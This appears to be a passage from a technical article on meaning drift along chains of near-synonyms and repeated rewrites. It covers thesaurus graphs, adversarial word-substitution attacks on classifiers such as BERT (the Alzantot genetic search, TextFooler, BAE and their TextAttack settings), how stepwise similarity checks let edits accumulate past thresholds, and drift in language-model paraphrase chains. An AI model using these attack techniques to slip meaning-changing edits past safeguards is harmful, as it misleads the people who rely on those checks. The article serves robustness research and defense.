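The standard method is breadth-first search. Starting from "boiling", the program collects every word one link away, then every new word one link away from those, and so on until it finds nothing new. The round in which a word turns up is its distance from "boiling", and all the words found form the component of "boiling". To look for dangerous chains, a developer can take each antonym pair in a dictionary, run this search from one word, and note the round in which the other turns up, if it does. A distance of 1 means that the table lists two opposites as synonyms,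 and the developer should delete that link.

If some links run in only one direction, the program has to take that direction into account and search from both ends. Chodorow, Ravin and Sachar, in *A Tool for Investigating the Synonymy Relation in a Sense Disambiguated Thesaurus*, found that 62% of the links in *The New Collins Thesaurus* had no reverse link. For example, "part" listed "department" as a synonym, but "department" did not list "part". In the fifty entries they examined, leaving aside synonyms without an entry of their own, about 68% of the asymmetries looked like oversights by the editors, and 18% arose because one word was more general, as "book" is more general than "manual". So adding every missing reverse link mostly repairs a table, but also allows some bad replacements.

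Synonym graphs tend to have one huge component and many tiny ones. The lexical database WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms called synsets. In *Using WordNet to Measure Semantic Orientations of Adjectives*, Kamps, Marx and colleagues linked any two words that share a synset. Wolfram's blog post *The Distance between "Zero" and "Hero"* builds a similar graph from Mathematica's dictionary data.

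| Graph | Words in largest component | Words in next largest |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet adjectives | 5,427 (25% of all adjectives) | 30 |
| WordNet verbs | 6,365 (57% of all verbs) | 14 |
| WordNet nouns | 10,922 (10% of all nouns) | 52 |
| Mathematica's dictionary data | just under 20,000 | 37 |

Kamps and colleagues point out that this fits the theory of random graphs. If links are placed at random, a giant component forms once points average more than one link each. Links between synonyms are not random, but most tables allow several per word, so a developer should expect a giant component.

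### Chains between opposites

People were finding chains between opposites before they had computers to search for them. In *Beyond Language* (1967), Dmitri Borgmann got from "black" to "white" through "dark", "obscure", "hidden", "concealed", "snug", "comfortable", "easy", "simple" and "pure". In *Websterian Synonym Chains* (*Word Ways*, 1988), Eckler checked these links and needed two editions of Webster's dictionary to find them all.

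Eckler also describes the work of Ron Hardin at Bell Laboratories, which A. K. Dewdney had reported in *Scientific American* in August 1987. Hardin used a computer to build several thousand chains from *The New Collins Thesaurus*. Dewdney's ten examples took four to seven steps, but the great majority of the chains reportedly took three or fewer.

Chodorow and colleagues' figures for the same thesaurus help explain why the chains are so short. The thesaurus has 16,794 entries, each with about 13 usable synonyms, so four steps from any entry offer up to 13⁴ = 28,561 routes, more than the number of entries. Many routes lead to the same word, but a short chain between two unrelated words is still not surprising.

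To make his chains stricter, Eckler took every link from a single dictionary, the ninth edition of Webster's Collegiate. He marked whether each link ran one way or both, and built a separate chain for each direction. His chain from "good" to "bad" has 20 links, and the one from "bad" to "good" has 11. He left open whether shorter ones existed.

WordNet contains a much shorter one. Kamps and Marx, in *Words with Attitude*, found the path good–sound–heavy–big–bad, which has five words and four steps. "Strong" is six steps from "weak", and "active" is twelve from "passive". Kamps and Marx had hoped to measure how positive a word is by its distance from "good". But by the triangle inequality, a word n steps from "good" is at most n + 4 steps from "bad", so being close to "good" means little. They used the difference between the two distances instead:

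EVA(w) = (d(w, bad) − d(w, good)) / d(good, bad).

The score runs from 1 for "good" to −1 for "bad". In a later test, Kamps and colleagues found that it agreed with hand-made lists of positive and negative words for 68% of 349 adjectives. On any shortest path between "good" and "bad", the score falls in equal steps by definition, here from 1 to 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, whatever the words in between mean. The even decline is therefore no evidence of a gradual change in meaning, and the score can't show where such a chain turns from good to bad.

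### Sense jumps and drift

Chains go wrong for two reasons, which call for different remedies. In a sense jump, a middle word has one meaning in the link before it and another in the link after it. American Scientist's *The Web of Words* (1999) gives the example of "light", a near-synonym of both "weightless" and "pale". In drift, the middle word keeps its sense, as "warm" does between "hot" and "lukewarm", but the meaning changes a little from each word to the next. Only drift is a true sorites, because reasoning from "weightless" to "pale" confuses two meanings of "light" and doesn't depend on the tolerance principle.

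Writers don't always distinguish gradual drift from a jump between two senses of a word. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues, 2026) gives a Turkish chain from *sıcak* (hot) through *acı* and *üzüntü* (sadness) to *depresyon* (depression) as an example of "semantic drift". But *acı* means both "spicy" and "pain", so the main break in the chain is a jump between senses.

A rough test is to try each word of the chain in the same phrase. "Hot water", "warm water" and "lukewarm water" all make sense, and "warm" means the same throughout. The path from "good" to "bad" needs a new phrase for every link. Good advice is sound advice, a sound sleeper is a heavy sleeper, a heavy eater is a big eater, and a big mistake is a bad mistake. Kamps and Marx don't name the senses involved, so these phrases are only plausible readings.

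We can still prove that every middle word on this path changes its sense. In WordNet, each sense of a word belongs to one synset. If "sound" had the same sense in both its links, then "good", "sound" and "heavy" would all be in one synset, and the path could go straight from "good" to "heavy". But this is a shortest path, so "sound" must change its sense. The same argument applies to "heavy" and "big", and to the middle words of every shortest path in a graph that links words by shared synsets, so none of these paths shows drift within one WordNet sense.

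Eckler's chain from "light" to "dark" mixes the two causes. He doesn't list the senses, so the phrases here come from ordinary usage:

| Link | Phrases that fit | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| light–bright | a light room, a bright room | Very little |
| bright–clever | a bright pupil, a clever pupil | Jump: "bright" now means intelligent |
| clever–cunning | a clever plan, a cunning plan | Drift: a hint of trickery |
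| cunning–sly | a cunning plan, a sly plan | Drift: trickery becomes deceit |
| sly–furtive | a sly plan, a furtive plan | Drift: deceit becomes stealth |
| furtive–secret | a furtive plan, a secret plan | Drift: the hint of guilt goes |
| secret–hidden | a secret plan, a hidden plan | Drift: from unknown to out of sight |
| hidden–obscure | a hidden meaning, an obscure meaning | Drift: from concealed to hard to make out |
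| obscure–dark | an obscure corner, a dark corner | Jump: "obscure" now means dim |

The chain changes sense at "bright" and again at "obscure", so the description of a plan shifts in small steps from clever to hidden, even though many clever plans are public.

### What sense labels can fix

Listing senses instead of words in the table breaks the chain from "light" to "dark". "Bright" becomes two entries, bright₁ (full of light) and bright₂ (intelligent), with no link between them. Splitting "obscure" in the same way cuts the chain again near the other end. Splitting a word is better than deleting a link, because "bright" can still replace both "light" and "clever" in the right contexts.

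Labels don't help with the plan or with "warm". Both links of "warm" belong to the same sense, so both remain. A lexicographer could split "warm" into "nearly hot" and "only just warm", but those two senses would be near-synonyms, so the chain would run through one more link. How much of a chain counts as drift therefore depends partly on how finely a dictionary divides its senses. The version of WordNet that American Scientist described had 26 senses for the adjective "light".

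WordNet also relies on cut-offs, which its editors set when they decided which senses belong together. A chain of links between labelled senses can therefore never leave its synset, and a developer who uses synsets as a table accepts the editors' cut-offs.

Sense labels also depend on how well the thesaurus separates senses. Starting from "house", Chodorow and colleagues reached 89% of the nouns in the Collins thesaurus. They then had a program label each synonym with a sense number, started again from the first sense of "house", and reached 85% of the noun senses. They blamed poor separation of senses in the thesaurus, where one sense of "building" mixed the act of building, the thing built and its design. The 85% is therefore not good evidence of how much meaning drifts.

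Comparing each new sense with the starting word worked far better. Chodorow and colleagues accepted a new sense only if at least two of its synonyms were also among the words one or two links from "house". The search then stopped at 173 senses, or 1.4% of the total, though these still included "scene" and "environment".

Tables based on word vectors usually have one vector per word, so there are no senses to label. When testing a classifier, Jia and colleagues compensated for this by using a language model to reject any substitute that made the sentence much less probable. This can catch sense jumps, because "a pale lunch" is an unlikely phrase even though "a light lunch" is common, but it can't be expected to catch drift, because "lukewarm water" is a normal phrase.

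### Counter-fitting and the class of 19,122 words

Jia and colleagues' vectors come from counter-fitting, a method that Mrkšić and colleagues published in 2016 because antonyms are often close together in ordinary word vectors. The method takes existing vectors and lists of known synonyms and antonyms, from sources such as WordNet, then moves the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms further apart.

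This makes direct links between antonyms less likely, but it doesn't prevent chains. Suppose counter-fitting puts "good" and "bad" 2.0 apart, and the table accepts links of up to 0.5. By the triangle inequality, a chain between them needs at least 2.0 ÷ 0.5 = 4 links. Pushing the two words further apart raises that minimum but doesn't rule out a chain. Ruling one out would require every word on the "good" side to be more than 0.5 from every word on the "bad" side. Counter-fitting moves the pairs on its lists, which doesn't guarantee such a gap.

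Jia and colleagues considered a very simple way to make a classifier robust using their table. They would group words into classes by taking the transitive closure of the neighbour lists, then give every word in a class the same vector, so that no allowed substitution could change the classifier's answer. But 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into a single class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The classifier would therefore have given the same answer for "a good film" and "a terrible film". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours, so this class held about three quarters of the words that had any.

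This result shows that keeping antonyms apart pair by pair is not enough if software then follows chains or merges the words they join. Because each word has only one vector, the result doesn't show how many of the chains involve sense jumps and how many involve drift. SAFER, a later certification method, also uses words joined by chains.

### Merging words one at a time

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, give similar words a shared code without computing the closure. A classifier then reads the codes instead of the words. Their algorithm, the Synonym Encoding Method, works as follows:

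1. Sort the vocabulary by frequency, and take the most frequent word that has no code yet.
2. Find up to ten of its nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5, using counter-fitted vectors.
3. If any of these neighbours has a code, give the word the code of the closest one that does. Otherwise, let the word be its own code.
4. Give the same code to every neighbour that still lacks one, and return to step 1.

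To see how this handles drift, suppose that only adjacent temperature words are within 0.5 of each other, and that "lukewarm" is slightly closer to "warm" than to "cool". Suppose also that the order of frequency is hot, cold, warm, cool, boiling, lukewarm. "Hot" has no coded neighbours, so it becomes its own code, which "warm" and "boiling" then take. "Cold" also becomes its own code, which "cool" takes. "Lukewarm" comes last, when both its neighbours have codes, and takes the code "hot" from "warm" because "warm" is closer.

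The result depends on the order:

| First words in order of frequency | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| hot, cold | boiling, hot, warm, lukewarm / cool, cold |
| cool, hot | boiling, hot, warm / lukewarm, cool, cold |
| warm, cool | all six words together |

In the last case, the algorithm copies the code for "warm" to "hot" and "lukewarm". It then copies that code from "lukewarm" to "cool" and from "cool" to "cold", and later from "hot" to "boiling". This reproduces the transitive closure, and the classifier can no longer distinguish boiling water from cold water.

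The other two orders keep the ends apart but separate a pair of near-synonyms. With the first order, replacing "lukewarm" with "cool" changes the code and may therefore change the classifier's answer. Wang and colleagues report that their method defended classifiers well against three attack programs, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. This is good evidence that the defence is useful, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because another attack could still exploit the boundaries between groups.

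### Stability and fidelity

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) makes the choice between merging and separating explicit. It deals with typos, and links two words if they share a possible misspelling. "At" and "about" share none, but links through rarer words such as "abet" put them in the same connected component.

A good code for each word has to meet two competing demands. Stability means that a word and its altered forms receive few different codes. Fidelity means that different words keep different codes, so that a classifier can still do its job. Jones and colleagues define them as

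Stab = −Σ ρ(w) × |B(w)| and Fid = −Σ ρ(w) × ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖².

Here ρ(w) is the frequency of the word w, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that w and its allowed alterations can receive. The vector v(w) has a 1 in the coordinate for w and 0 everywhere else, and μ(w) is the average of these vectors over the group containing w, weighted by frequency. The aim is to maximize γ × Fid + (1 − γ) × Stab. The best groups are whole components when γ = 0 and single words when γ = 1.

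Jones and colleagues say that their approach extends easily to synonyms, and we can try the formula on the temperature words. Suppose "hot" and "cold" each account for 35% of uses, "warm" for 15%, "cool" for 10%, "boiling" for 4% and "lukewarm" for 1%. Set γ to 0.3, the value they used for typos:

| Grouping | Stab | Fid | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | −1.00 | −0.72 | −0.916 |
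| Cut between "lukewarm" and "cool" | −1.11 | −0.44 | −0.909 |
| Cut between "warm" and "lukewarm" | −1.16 | −0.44 | −0.944 |

The best of these separates the two most frequent words and puts the boundary between two rarer ones, where few substitutions will cross it. We can't tell from frequency where the meaning changes, but we can reasonably use it to choose between boundaries that seem equally good. The margin is small, though, and if all six words were equally common, they would stay together at the same γ.

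In the experiments on typos, Jones and colleagues compared whole components with groups built by merging clusters as long as this improved a combined score for stability and fidelity. Averaged over six tasks, classifiers that read component codes were right on 72.7% of ordinary texts, and on 70.0% no matter which allowed typos an attacker chose. The merged groups did better on both measures, with 76.1% and 71.3%. Without codes, the same underlying model, BERT, scored 86.2% on ordinary text but only 6.6% under attack.

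Whole components therefore worked fairly well for typos. They would probably do worse for synonyms, at least in classifying film reviews, because a group that contains both "good" and "terrible" removes the information the classifier needs.

### Overlapping groups

These methods put each word in only one group. Groups can instead overlap, as the tolerance classes described earlier do. Each of those classes is a clique, a set of words in which every word is linked to every other.

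A developer might want three things from a grouping:

- Any two near-synonyms share a group.
- Any two words in the same group are near-synonyms.
- Each word belongs to only one group.

No grouping can provide all three, because near-synonymy is not transitive. Each method gives up something different:

| Method | Near-synonyms share a group | Groups contain only near-synonyms | One group per word |
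|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive closure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Synonym Encoding | Not always | Not always | Yes |
| Overlapping cliques | Yes | Yes | No |

Few groups in real tables avoid the conflict. In the Collins thesaurus, Chodorow and colleagues found only 27 sets of words whose links were both symmetric and transitive. Twenty-six were pairs, such as "cemetery" and "necropolis", and one was the triple "triad", "trinity" and "trio". Numbering the senses raised the total to 86.

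Cliques are the best choice for controlling which words may replace which. They don't suit a classifier that needs one code per word, because "warm" would get one code from its clique with "hot" and another from its clique with "lukewarm".

Tosun and colleagues tried a compromise between closure and cliques on a graph of 15 million Turkish terms. Closure lets a term join a cluster if it is linked to one member, while a clique requires links to all of them. Their rule requires links to more than 51% of the members, which limits drift but doesn't prevent it. If only neighbouring temperature words are linked, "lukewarm" can't join "hot" and "warm", because it is linked to just one of the two. If words two places apart are also linked, "cool" can join "hot", "warm" and "lukewarm", because it is linked to all but "hot". "Boiling" and "cold" can't join the resulting group of four, because each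 is linked to only half of it.

Clusters may overlap at this stage, but the method then assigns each term to one cluster. The Turkish word *yüz*, which means both "face" and "hundred", ends up with the words for "face". The clusters are small, with a median of three terms and a maximum of 86, and Tosun and colleagues take this as a sign that drift is limited. Size is weak evidence, because even a cluster of three can contain a wrong word. About 24% of the pairs that their classifier labelled as synonyms in validation were antonyms or merely related terms.

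### Deciding which links to cut

It makes sense for a developer to start by deleting direct links between antonyms and splitting ambiguous words into separate senses. The remaining chains are mostly due to drift in meaning, and breaking them requires removing acceptable replacements.

Menger's theorem, a result in graph theory, states that the smallest number of links whose removal separates two words equals the largest number of chains between them that share no links. Kamps and Marx report several five-word paths from "good" to "bad" in WordNet, so removing one link might not be enough to separate those words. In the temperature chain, removing any one of the five links separates "boiling" from "cold".

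The graph gives no reason to remove one of those five links rather than another, so the choice has to depend on the purpose of the text. For a warning about scalding, the link between "hot" and "warm" is a natural one to remove. For instructions on storing milk, it might be the one between "lukewarm" and "cool".

Developers don't need to cut anything from the table if they replace each word at most once, using the original word's list. Chains matter when software merges words or runs again on text it has already edited.

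## Comparing each edit with the original or with the previous version

Software that edits a text in several steps can test each new version in two ways. An anchored check compares it with the original, and a stepwise check compares it with the previous version. The two checks always agree about the first edit, but they can disagree about later ones.

### Why only the stepwise check allows unlimited drift

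Let T₀ be the original, Tₖ the version after k edits, d a distance between texts, and e the largest distance the check accepts. The two checks are then

anchored: d(T₀, Tₖ) ≤ e

stepwise: d(Tₖ₋₁, Tₖ) ≤ e.

An anchored check keeps the last version within e of the original after any number of edits, while a stepwise check allows it to be up to n × e away after n edits. If only neighbouring temperature words count as close, "boiling" can become "cold" in five edits under a stepwise check, but it can't get past "hot" under an anchored one.

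The anchored check is more lenient than the stepwise check about some edits. Suppose a program has changed the original word "warm" to "hot". An anchored check accepts "lukewarm" as the next version because it is close to "warm", but a stepwise check rejects it as too far from "hot". This leniency does no harm if only the final text matters.

The result of a stepwise check also depends on the edits that produced the text. An anchored check depends only on the text and the original, so a developer can define the perturbation set as every text within e of the original. For a stepwise check, the set would have to include every text that some permitted series of edits can reach.

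### The Alzantot search and Jia's corrections

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, described an attack that evolves a population of 60 edited texts for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the program combines pairs of promising texts and then alters each result as follows:

1. Pick a word at random from the current text, favouring words with many near neighbours.
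2. Find its eight nearest neighbours, and discard any that are more than 0.5 away in the counter-fitted vectors.
3. Keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, according to a language model.
4. Insert the one that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label.

The current text may already contain substitutions. If "hot" has become "warm", step 2 looks up the neighbours of "warm", so the check is stepwise. The attack could change at most 20% of the words in a film review, but this limit still allows one word to change several times.

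The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews. When 20 volunteers labelled edited reviews as positive or negative, 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. But when they saw the two versions side by side, they gave an average rating of 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). These ratings don't show how much of the difference came from chains and how much from accumulation.

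Besides the "semantic drift" that comes from changing one word repeatedly, Jia and colleagues criticized this attack for the computation needed to run the language model again in every round. They also objected that changing one word could allow or forbid changes to other words, which made it hard to say what the attacker was allowed to do. For example, a language model would probably reject "powerful" as a substitute for "strong" in "strong tea", but if the program first changes "tea" to "brew", "powerful brew" may pass.

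Their two rules overlap. One fixes each word's list of replacements from the original text, and the other forbids changing a word more than once. Either rule alone would have prevented chains of words. With fixed lists, a second replacement comes from the same list as the first, and without repeated changes, the word being replaced is always the original one.

With fixed lists, the language model evaluates each substitute only alongside the original words, so substitutes that work individually may not work together. For example, "make a decision" can become "reach a decision" or "make a choice", but making both changes gives the unidiomatic "reach a choice".

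Accounts differ on whether the earlier attack changed the same word more than once. The description published by Alzantot and colleagues doesn't rule it out, but *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level* (Wang, Jin and He, 2019) describes the attack as choosing only words that have not yet changed. OpenAttack, a software library with its own version of the attack, returns to a changed word only when every word that has substitutes has changed. Even then, it can't produce a chain of words, because it looks up the neighbours of the original words before the search begins. The objection about drift therefore applies to the published description but not to every program based on it.

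Unlike Jia, Wang and colleagues let their attack replace a word repeatedly, each time looking up synonyms of the current word, so that it could reach more substitutes and undo poor early choices. They capped the number of replacements per position to guarantee that the final word was still a synonym of the original, but a cap can't guarantee this. The cap is five in TextAttack, a library that reimplements many published attacks, and five steps are enough to get from "boiling" to "cold".

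In one example, the attack turned "a warm and enjoyable experience" into "a lukewarm and agreeable experience", and the classifier changed its label for the review from positive to negative. The new label was partly justified, since "lukewarm" is not praise. Still, volunteers labelled the texts from this attack slightly more accurately than those from the Alzantot attack, so repeated replacement did not make the labels harder to recognise overall. This attack also usually needed to change fewer words than Alzantot.

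### The choice as a software setting

In TextAttack, every similarity check has a setting called compare_against_original. If it is true, the check is anchored, and if it is false, the check is stepwise. A separate rule, RepeatModification, removes words that have already changed from the list of words the program may edit. The library's ready-made versions of published attacks, which it calls recipes, combine the two in different ways:

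| Attack | Text used for comparison | Can a word change twice? |
|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Previous version | No |
| Jia and colleagues | Original | No |
| TextFooler | Previous version, for sentence similarity | No |
| BAE | Original, for sentence similarity | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Previous version | Yes, up to five times |

Only the last recipe can replace the same word more than once. In the other four, each word is still the original when it is replaced, so TextAttack's word-distance check gives the same result whether it compares the replacement with the original or with the previous version.

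The choice of which version to compare with still matters for checks that use the surrounding words. When TextFooler changes a third word in a passage, its sentence-similarity check compares the new passage with one that already contains the first two changes. Each version can therefore be close to the one before while the passage moves away from the original. The number of words in the text limits how many of these changes can accumulate.

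*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2020) describes TextFooler inconsistently. It defines a valid result as one that is similar enough to the original, but its algorithm compares each candidate with the current, partly edited text. The algorithm uses the original only at the end, to choose the most similar of the candidates that fool the classifier. TextAttack follows the algorithm.

BAE, an attack by Siddhant Garg and Goutham Ramakrishnan, takes its substitutes from the language model BERT. TextAttack's notes on BAE quote an email in which an author explains that the original code compared each edit with the previous version, as TextFooler's did, to make the comparison between the two attacks fair. The author suggests comparing with the original text instead, and TextAttack's recipe does so, which is a stricter kind of check than the original code used. The author adds that the change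 is trivial for replacing words but may be harder for inserting them. An insertion shifts all the later words, so it is less obvious which part of the original text to compare.

Thresholds can also change when an attack is reimplemented. BAE's published threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of 0.64 radians. TextAttack assumes that the original code allowed 0.2 radians, and converts this to an angular similarity of 0.936. Its recipe then uses 0.936 as a cosine threshold, which allows 0.36 radians.

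Users may never see these choices, because TextAttack can run TextFooler from a single command that specifies only the recipe, the classifier and the number of texts. An auditor should read the recipe's source code as well as the paper it is based on.

### How far TextFooler's threshold could reach

TextFooler measures similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns a piece of text into a vector. TextAttack calculates angular similarity from the angle θ between two vectors, in radians:

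similarity = 1 − θ/π.

According to TextAttack's notes on TextFooler, the original code left out the division by π, so its threshold of 0.5 allowed an angle of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The equivalent threshold in the library is 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.841. If every edit uses the whole allowance and all of them move the vector in the same direction, the result is as follows:

| Edits | Angle from the original | Cosine | Angular similarity | Anchored check at 0.841 |
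|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 radians | 0.88 | 0.841 | Accepts |
| 2 | 1.0 radians | 0.54 | 0.682 | Rejects |
| 3 | 1.5 radians | 0.07 | 0.523 | Rejects |

After three edits, the vectors for the original and the latest version are almost at right angles, yet a stepwise check, which compares each version with the previous one, has accepted every edit. An anchored check, which compares each version with the original, would have rejected the second edit at the same threshold.

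This is a worst case. TextFooler picks words for their effect on the classifier, not to keep moving the vector in one direction. If each step were at right angles to the path back to the original, three full steps would give a cosine of 0.88³, or about 0.68. That is an angle of 0.83 radians, which an anchored check would still reject. Most edits probably use much less than the full allowance. When Jin and colleagues attacked a classifier based on BERT, the average similarity between original and final texts was 0.86 for film reviews averaging 215 words and 0.65 for reviews averaging 20 words. If these scores are on the same scale as the original threshold of 0.5, as they presumably are, both averages are well above it.

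#### What the window leaves out

The check compares only a 15-word window around the word that has just changed with the same window in the earlier text. The angles in the table therefore apply to a window, and only edits close enough to share one can add up in this way.

TextAttack's version of the check automatically passes texts shorter than 15 words, so the anchored and stepwise settings give the same result for them. The sentences that Jin and colleagues attacked in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, average only eight words. In the attacks on BERT, the final versions had an average similarity to the originals of 0.45 with the similarity check and 0.44 without it, as one would expect if the check was hardly ever applied. For the 20-word reviews, removing the check lowered the average more, from 0.65 to 0.58.

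### What anchoring doesn't solve

Comparing each word with the original prevents chains but not accumulation, as the sentence about the annoyed guests shows. An anchored check on a passage limits accumulation better because it compares all the passage's changes with the original at once. But with a 15-word window, two edits at least eight words apart usually fall outside each other's windows. A 215-word review has room for more than 20 such edits, and the check would evaluate each one as if it were the only change. Anchored and stepwise checks would then give the same results. To limit accumulation over the whole review, a developer has to compare the whole text with the original or set a budget.

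An anchored check needs a similarity measure that works at larger distances, because it compares the original with texts that may contain many edits, while a stepwise check compares texts that differ by only one. All the edits in an anchored check also share a single limit. If the limit is 0.5 radians and ten equal edits move the vector in the same direction, each can move it by at most 0.05 radians. A developer who wants to allow ten ordinary substitutions may therefore have to raise the limit, but a higher limit may also allow a single edit that reverses the meaning. No threshold can separate the two cases if the measure gives them the same score, and sentence encoders don't always detect a changed meaning.

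An anchored check also requires the software to keep the original. TextAttack treats the input to each run as the original. If someone feeds the output of one run into the next, the next run checks its edits against a text that has already changed, and its record of changed words starts empty. The series is then stepwise from one run to the next, even though each run is anchored. To prevent this, a developer has to store the first text and compare the result of every run with it.

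## Measuring drift when a language model rewrites a text repeatedly

A language model that keeps rewriting its own output produces a chain of whole texts. Its input in each round is usually only an instruction and the latest version, so after the first round it can't compare its new text with the original. Researchers have run such chains for 5 to 500 rounds. Some texts drift steadily from the original, some settle into a form that hardly changes, and some lose a fact in a single round.

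### Plotting two curves

To tell these outcomes apart, a developer can score every version with the same similarity measure both stepwise (against the version before) and anchored (against the original), and plot the two curves. They start at the same value and then differ in shape:

| Outcome | Similarity to the previous version | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | Stays high | Keeps falling |
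| Fixed point | Rises to 1 | Levels off |
| Cycle of two versions | Levels off below 1 | Alternates between two values |
| Sudden loss | Drops in one round, then recovers | Drops in the same round and stays low |

In an experiment in *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026), a small model with 1.5 billion parameters passed on a work briefing six times, seeing only the previous message each time. After the third message, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one. The wrong name survived all three remaining rounds in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format of the messages. In those chains, comparing the name in each message with the one before it would have found no error in rounds four, five and six, even though the name differed from the original briefing in all three.

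Few studies report both the distance between consecutive versions and the distance from the original. *PADBen* (2025), a test of programs that detect AI-written text, measures the distance between consecutive paraphrases and to separate reference texts. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, define both measures but plot the stepwise one, which can show that a chain has settled but not how far it is from the original.

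The similarity measure has to respond to meaning, because changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams alters only one character but ruins the recipe. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) therefore uses a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document. The recipe program treats 200 g and 0.2 kg as the same but penalises 800 g heavily. General-purpose measures, including a language model acting as judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in these scores.

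Measuring drift requires comparing the final version with the original, because someone who reads only the final version can miss what was lost. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that people rated texts that had passed through a chain of AI systems as more polished and credible, even though the factual information had degraded.

### Drift in small steps

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models with seven to nine billion parameters translate English texts into another language and back 100 times, with instructions to preserve all the original meaning. To measure drift, they had another model split each version into single facts and check how many of them the original supported.

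The share of facts supported by the original fell gradually, and faster for some languages than for others. When Llama-3.1-8B translated news articles, the average slope was −0.018 through Thai but only −0.004 through French. In chains that passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round, the share collapsed almost at once. It was only 5.4% after ten rounds and 4% after 100.

One article that was repeatedly translated through Thai began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the car was only damaged. After ten, a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and after 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation. By round 100, the compensation went to a small car. This is only partly a sorites, because a reader might accept "damaged" for "wrote off", but changing a fine into compensation is not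 an acceptable edit. Someone comparing neighbouring versions could have caught that change.

A paragraph that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) print in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* comes closer. The model paraphrased it repeatedly, and one claim about Australia changed as follows:

| Round | Australia … |
|---|---|
| Original | "is the best country in the world" |
| 1 | "stands out as the best country in the world" |
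| 2 | "is considered the best country in the world" |
| 3 | "is often regarded as the best country in the world" |
| 4 | "is often viewed as one of the best countries globally" |
| 5 | "is often regarded as one of the best countries in the world" |

Most of these steps look harmless, though a strict reader might object to the fourth. Together they turn a flat assertion into a report that many people think highly of Australia.

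#### From "may" to "is"

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied a similar change in the opposite direction, from cautious claims to confident ones. They had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, feeding each output back in for up to five rounds. A judge model then compared each version with the original to determine which expressed more certainty. It received every pair in both orders, with neither text labeled as the original. On a sample of 240 pairs, the judge agreed more closely with the average human rating than a typical human rater did.

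Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. The share that had become less certain stayed about the same. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round, with little after that. The difference may be because the radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per word, so there was more left to weaken.

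The changes mostly go in one direction, so they can add up. But a rising share of altered sentences doesn't prove that each sentence changed gradually. The share could also rise because a few more sentences lost a "may" outright in each round. The stepwise curve could settle this. If the judge saw no clear difference between any two neighbouring versions but a clear one between the first and the last, the chain would be a sorites.

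### Settling into a fixed point or a cycle

Many chains of rewrites eventually stop changing the text. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times, with instructions to improve the writing while preserving all claims, methods, results and numbers. They measured the edit distance between consecutive versions, which is the number of character changes divided by the length of the longer text. With the temperature at 0, a setting that makes the model choose the most probable next word, this distance fell from 0.0592 in the first round to 0.0003 in the last. Every abstract reached a point where a revision changed nothing, after 2.6 rounds on average, but four of the 50 changed again in the final round.

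A stepwise distance of zero shows only that the text has stopped changing, which can happen after it has lost a fact. Wu and colleagues therefore had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the original, first and final versions of ten abstracts. It gave all ten full marks for technical accuracy. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and Gemini is a general-purpose model of the kind that Laban and colleagues found unreliable for judging fine differences.

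Other chains alternate between two versions. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the model Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly turned "We begin with a prologue" into "We start with a prologue" and back again. They found that chains usually reached a fixed point or short cycle when the model always chose the most probable word, but kept changing when it chose words with some randomness. After 450 rounds with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the chains were still producing sentences that had not appeared before. Geng and colleagues counted any difference in wording as new, so these sentences did not necessarily have new meanings.

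Wang and colleagues found approximate cycles in longer texts too. They ran 15 rounds with several models and measured how closely each version matched the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

where d is the edit distance. A perfect cycle of two versions gives τ = 1. For English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. Similarity in meaning to the original dropped in the first round and then stayed roughly level for most models. Wang and colleagues explain the cycles by the fact that paraphrasing is reversible: if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and the model finds its way back.

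Once a chain of rewrites settles, further rounds take the text no further from the original, so the changes don't add up as they would in a sorites. But a cycle in the wording can hide a slow change in meaning. In the paragraph about Australia, the odd-numbered versions resemble one another, yet "the best country" in round three becomes "one of the best countries" by round five.

#### Estimating where a chain will settle

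Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, estimate a chain's destination from its start and end points. They ran six models for 50 rounds on 20 texts and measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. None of these is a measure of meaning, but the method would work for any score. It fits a straight line,

p₅₀ = I + s × p₀,

where p₀ is a text's score at the start and p₅₀ its score after 50 rounds. If s is between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly leads to the value I / (1 − s), whatever the starting point. Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor and 1 − s its strength.

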